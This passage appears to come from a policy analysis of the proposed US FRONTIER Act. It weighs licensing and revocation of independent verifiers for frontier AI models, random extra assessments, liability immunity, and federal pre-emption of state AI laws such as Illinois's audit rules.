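The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat that an IVO will lose its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Fathom, named in the California Senate analysis as the source of SB 813, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods and that revocation will remove bad verifiers.

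Competition between verifiers may not improve their methods, because many developers will prefer the most lenient licensed verifier to the most thorough one. Catastrophes are also too rare to expose bad verifiers quickly. Suppose a lenient verifier's approval raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%. There would still be a 90% chance of ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), in which case the verifier would look as reliable as its stricter competitors.

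The bill's rules on extra assessments offer a better remedy. The under secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and could do this for a random sample of reports every year. A second verifier, chosen by the government, would often discover leniency long before an accident exposed it. Random assignment of verifiers, which Anthropic suggested in June, would go further, but none of the three texts requires it.

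Lawsuits would do very little to discipline verifiers. The FRONTIER Act makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for this, since a single disaster could bankrupt any verifier and few would enter the business without protection. But it means the government has to use its licensing powers, because private plaintiffs can't make up for an inactive under secretary.

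### Pre-emption of state law

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than Congress does, while a federal floor sets a minimum that they can exceed. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in safety transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws.

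Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national approach. He warns about conflicting definitions and the cost to smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

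The estimate and the concern for small firms are not very relevant to audits of frontier developers. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and the audit rules in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act both exempt small companies. Duplication is a better argument for a national rule, because a developer sells the same model in every state, and preparing for several audits of the same safeguards would take up the time of the staff who maintain them.

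Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad pre-emption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the June draft's freeze. His own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He was one of 203 state lawmakers who warned in June that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

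Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its pre-emption clause.

The July bill would also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. If it became law on 1 March 2027 and courts read "new" obligations to include those in recent state laws, Illinois could no longer enforce its rules on incident reports, but Commerce would have until 28 August to open a federal channel for them. Federal audits would not have to begin until March 2028, two months after Illinois's were due to start, and licensed IVOs would start later still. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

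Trahan's November outline replaces the ceiling with a floor that states could exceed. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel as Schruers and Fiefia, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A floor would at least preserve those protections until Congress did so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective", and the answer isn't always obvious. A developer that earned $600 million last year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law but not under the July bill. For the largest developers, though, the federal check is stricter, because it assesses whether their safeguards are adequate.

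Illinois already has a way to reduce the duplication. Its act directs the state to designate federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter, so that complying with them can also satisfy the state's rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If other states did the same, a developer could use one good federal audit in all of them, and the states could return to their own rules if federal enforcement weakened. Companies would still have to persuade each state that the federal audit was good enough, and Schruers wants Congress to remove that uncertainty.
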